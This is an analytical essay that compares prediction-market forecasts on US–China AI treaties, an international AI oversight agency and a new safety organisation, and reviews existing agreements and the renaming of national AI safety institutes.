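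The latest known forecast for the two countries being bound by a treaty before 2030 is therefore probably the 16% from October 2025.

### Signing a treaty and being bound by it

States normally sign a treaty before it binds them, so signing should be at least as likely as being bound. An exception is accession, in which a state joins an existing treaty without having signed it, as China did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. But accession hardly matters for a treaty that the United States and China would have to negotiate themselves.

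The forecasts pass this test. Dividing the October 2025 probability of being party by the probability of signing gives the chance that a signed treaty would also bind both countries in time:

16% ÷ 26% ≈ 62% for 2030, and 25% ÷ 40% ≈ 63% for 2035.

The figures from the previous winter give a slightly lower rate. On 26 December 2024 Metaculus showed 20%, 30% and 37% for being party by 2030, 2035 and 2040, and four weeks later it showed 35%, 59% and 71% for signing. Dividing the first set of figures by the second gives rates of 57%, 51% and 52%.

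Rates above 50% look a little optimistic for 2030. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, and neither has ratified it. A treaty signed in late 2029 would also have almost no time to be ratified before the 2030 deadline, but about a decade before the 2040 one. The implied rate should therefore rise with later deadlines, but in the winter figures it falls. That would be hard to justify if a single forecaster had given both figures, but two groups of about twenty people, answering on separate pages, can produce them without anyone being inconsistent.

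### Narrow treaties and loose agreements

A treaty that limits AGI would also count as a treaty that controls AI development, so it cannot be more likely than the broader event. The June 2026 forecasts, 5% for a treaty limiting AGI and 12% for the broader event, are consistent with this too. But they imply about a 40% chance that a treaty controlling AI development, if signed, would limit AGI. That seems high, because a treaty could qualify for the broader question merely by monitoring what companies do.

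*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to regulate models trained with more than a set number of calculations. The proposed thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold range. Many proposals would require safety tests or audits above the threshold, and some would also ban the development of models above a second, higher threshold. Only such a ban would clearly limit AGI. Either the 5% is somewhat high or the 12% is somewhat low, and the 12% comes from far fewer people.

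Metaculus gave a 9% chance that the US and China would agree before 2029 to limit frontier AI development. This is higher than the 5% for an AGI treaty, even though the deadline is a year earlier. The wording can explain the difference, because the agreement would not have to be a treaty or prevent anyone from reaching AGI.

Washington and Beijing reached a looser understanding in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, not adherence to the policy. A similar statement about training new models might count as an "agreement" but could not count as a treaty.

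Analysts who wrote about the US–China dialogue planned for September 2026 did not expect a treaty from it either, and the Center for American Progress said so directly. In *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, Asia Society expected the process to take at least one to two years and did not expect it to produce a single arms-control treaty. On that schedule, even a successful process would leave little time to sign and ratify a treaty before 2030. Asia Society also noted that China had no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

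### Can an agency at 47% stand beside a treaty at 12%?

The Metaculus question *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA, for oversight of transformative* (2023) opened three weeks before the Bletchley summit. An early copy of the question shows a forecast of 50%, with a range of 20% to 65%, so the 69 forecasters disagreed widely.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has its own founding treaty, dating from 1956 and separate from other nuclear agreements. An agency can therefore exist without an arms-control treaty, though its founding document may itself be a treaty. Both the United States and the Soviet Union joined the IAEA at the start.

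Suppose governments founded an AI agency in the same way, with the United States and China as members. The founding treaty would probably also resolve the signing question as Yes, since it would set up monitoring of AI development. All futures of this kind have to fit within the 12%. That leaves at least

47% − 12% = 35 percentage points

for agencies that one or both countries stay out of, or that rest on something weaker than a treaty, such as a UN resolution. These would have to make up about three quarters of the agency's total probability.

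This is a contradiction only if the agency question requires American and Chinese membership. Manifold, a site where people trade on forecasts with play money, ran a similar question, *Will a international AI watchdog body enter into force by May 30*. Under its rules, ratifying members "need NOT include" the leading countries by computing power, and traders gave the event a 64% chance. If Metaculus used a similar rule, 47% and 12% are logically compatible.

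The forecasts are still hard to believe together. An agency without the United States or China could not inspect many of the companies that build the strongest models, and governments might see little reason to pay for it. There is also little time to set one up. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA's statute took effect about three and a half years later, in July 1957. In June 2026, forecasters had about the same amount of time left, but no comparable proposal had American backing. A figure well below 40% would have been easier to defend.

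The forecast has also fallen less than the passage of time alone would explain. If the chance was 50% when the question opened, and an agency was equally likely to appear in any month, it should have been about 33% by June 2026. Metaculus instead showed 42% in one copy from that month, and the 47% comes from another copy with one more forecaster. Either people had become more hopeful about the remaining years or a few recent forecasts were shifting the number.

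Different groups have given very different answers to this question. Manifold's copy of the question is listed at 73% on another Manifold page, *Will the EU announce the creation of a new agency to oversee*. On a second Metaculus page, *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA, for oversight of transformative*, six forecasters gave 30% and guessed that the crowd's median would be 40%. Both copies appear to date from before 2025, so later news cannot explain much of the gap.

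### A new organisation with three G7 members

The question about a new safety organisation has less demanding criteria. A modest research centre or standards body might count if three G7 countries took part. An IAEA-like agency with three G7 members would very likely count too, so a new organisation should be considerably more likely than an agency over the same period.

The deadlines differ by a year. If the monthly chance is constant, 47% before 2030 becomes roughly 36% before 2029, compared with 49% for the organisation in the same list. If every IAEA-like agency had three G7 members, such agencies would account for about three quarters of that 49%, leaving little for easier kinds of organisation. This suggests inconsistency more clearly than the comparison with the treaty does. Many forecasters may have interpreted "like IAEA" loosely or never compared the two questions.

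The organisation forecast stood at 46.4% in early September 2025, when Metaculus ran a side question on whether it would be above 52% on 11 September. Forecasters gave that a 43% chance, and the question resolved No. By mid-October the main forecast had fallen to 40%, as a copy of RyanBeck's page shows.

The lowest figure, 35%, comes from a copy of Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety be* stored in July 2026. That copy shows fewer forecasters than the June copy, so the prediction is probably older. Among the factors that might affect the outcome, the page lists American opposition to AI safety agreements as lowering the probability and American opposition to international oversight as raising it. The latter makes sense if other G7 countries would respond by building their own organisation, but it could equally be a labelling mistake.

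### Which existing agreements would count

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the closest thing to a relevant treaty. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Israel, Norway, Iceland, Georgia, Moldova, Andorra and San Marino signed that day. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine were among the later signatories.

In February 2026 Longterm Wiki counted 17 signatories to the convention and listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway as having ratified it. The French listing looks doubtful because the EU signed as a bloc. Even if all three listings are correct, the convention was not yet in force, because it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members.

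The convention satisfies neither US–China treaty question, because China has not joined. China cannot simply sign, since it did not take part in the negotiations, but it could accede by invitation once the convention is in force. That is the only realistic way for both countries to be party to a treaty that China never signed. Even then, an administrator would have to decide whether the convention "controls or monitors AI development". It requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used, but it largely exempts research on systems that are not yet in use, so a strict reading would exclude it.

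The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, neither of which is a treaty. The panel's members serve as individual experts and write reports, and the dialogue is a forum for governments, so neither body can inspect AI developers. They should not count as an IAEA-like agency, and the Metaculus question about such an agency was still open ten months later. The panel is also unlikely to satisfy the G7 question, because it covers AI's benefits as well as its dangers and its members don't represent states.

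China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. A founding treaty without the United States would not count for either US–China question. The organisation could satisfy the agency question if its members gave it real oversight powers. To satisfy the G7 question, it would also need to focus on safety and include three members from a group of the United States and its allies, so it is unlikely to produce a Yes there.

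### The workshop of spring 2023

In spring 2023, before any of the summits, Metaculus held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The participants were experienced forecasters and specialists in AI and policy. According to Metaculus, they gave a median probability of 16% that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring "mutual transparency over large training runs".

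About 20 people attended the workshop, but only five or six answered a typical question. With so few answers, one person's change of mind can shift the median noticeably. The workshop's report advises readers to treat the numbers as having low to moderate resilience.

A transparency treaty is narrower than the treaty in the signing question, so it makes sense that its 16% is below the 35% of January 2025. It is above the 12% of June 2026, but the two forecasts are three years apart. The workshop produced no probability for an agency. An agency appears only in "Gatekeeper", a 2030 scenario in which a multinational nonprofit controls the single most capable AI system and the agency keeps rivals from building another.

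In one domestic forecast that can be compared with what happened, the panel gave a 15% chance that the United States would require developers to report large training runs by 2026. Scholefield and colleagues recount that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed such a requirement for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If the order met the workshop's definition, a 15% forecast would score about −174. But a single miss at 15% is unremarkable, and an American president can issue an order far more easily than two rival governments can conclude a treaty.

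The Metaculus conditional pair linking a US–China treaty to a TikTok ban had only 11 forecasters, too few to be informative, since two or three of them could account for the whole gap between its two answers.

### Safety institutes and their changing names

A search found no Metaculus question on whether a country would found an AI safety institute or whether the institutes would form a network. Forecasters had little time to ask about the first two institutes. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the UK institute on 26 October 2023 and launched it a week later at Bletchley, and the United States announced its own on 1 November. Forecasters had more warning of later ones. By March 2025, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada also had institutes or similar bodies, according to Scholefield and colleagues. Governments agreed at Seoul in May 2024 to pursue an international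 network, which first met in San Francisco that November.

The nearest Metaculus question, *Will Paul Christiano be publicly confirmed to be joining the US AI*, asked whether Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, would be confirmed as joining the American institute before 1 April 2024. It attracted 74 forecasters and resolved No. The Commerce Department announced his appointment on 16 April, so forecasters who correctly expected the hire but thought it would be confirmed before the deadline lost points.

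The UK institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, and in December the network replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its title with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". A question that counted bodies called "AI safety institute" would have recorded two closures that year, although both institutes were still government bodies that tested advanced models.

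Manifold's *If Trump is elected, will the shutdown of the US AI Safety* was a question on whether a shutdown would be announced in 2025. Traders disagreed about whether turning the institute into a new centre counted. One wrote that the institute had "been gutted/ceased to exist", since its director had left and the new centre had a different mission. Another replied that much of the new mission was the same safety work, including voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber and biological risks. The question resolved No on the grounds that the same organisation had been restructured, but one trader objected that a centre no longer devoted to safety met the spirit of a Yes.

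"No" was the better answer to the question as written, because nobody had announced a shutdown. A question about whether the US still had an AI safety institute would have been much harder to resolve. Metaculus has treated a reorganised body as a surviving one. It resolved that the Global Partnership on AI was still active in 2026, although the partnership had merged its work with the OECD's in 2024. Fourteen forecasters gave only a 33% chance that the partnership would be active in 2031.

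It can be just as hard to establish when an institute was founded. A Manifold question on Canada's institute required public evidence that it was operating, and under the question's rules a bare website would probably not be enough. In late 2025, months after Scholefield and colleagues had counted the institute as established, a trader looked for a staff list, a careers page and publications, and found only some of what the rules described. The question still resolved Yes. Anyone checking such evidence also has to make sure it concerns the right institute, because the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the renamed American centre are both known as CAISI.
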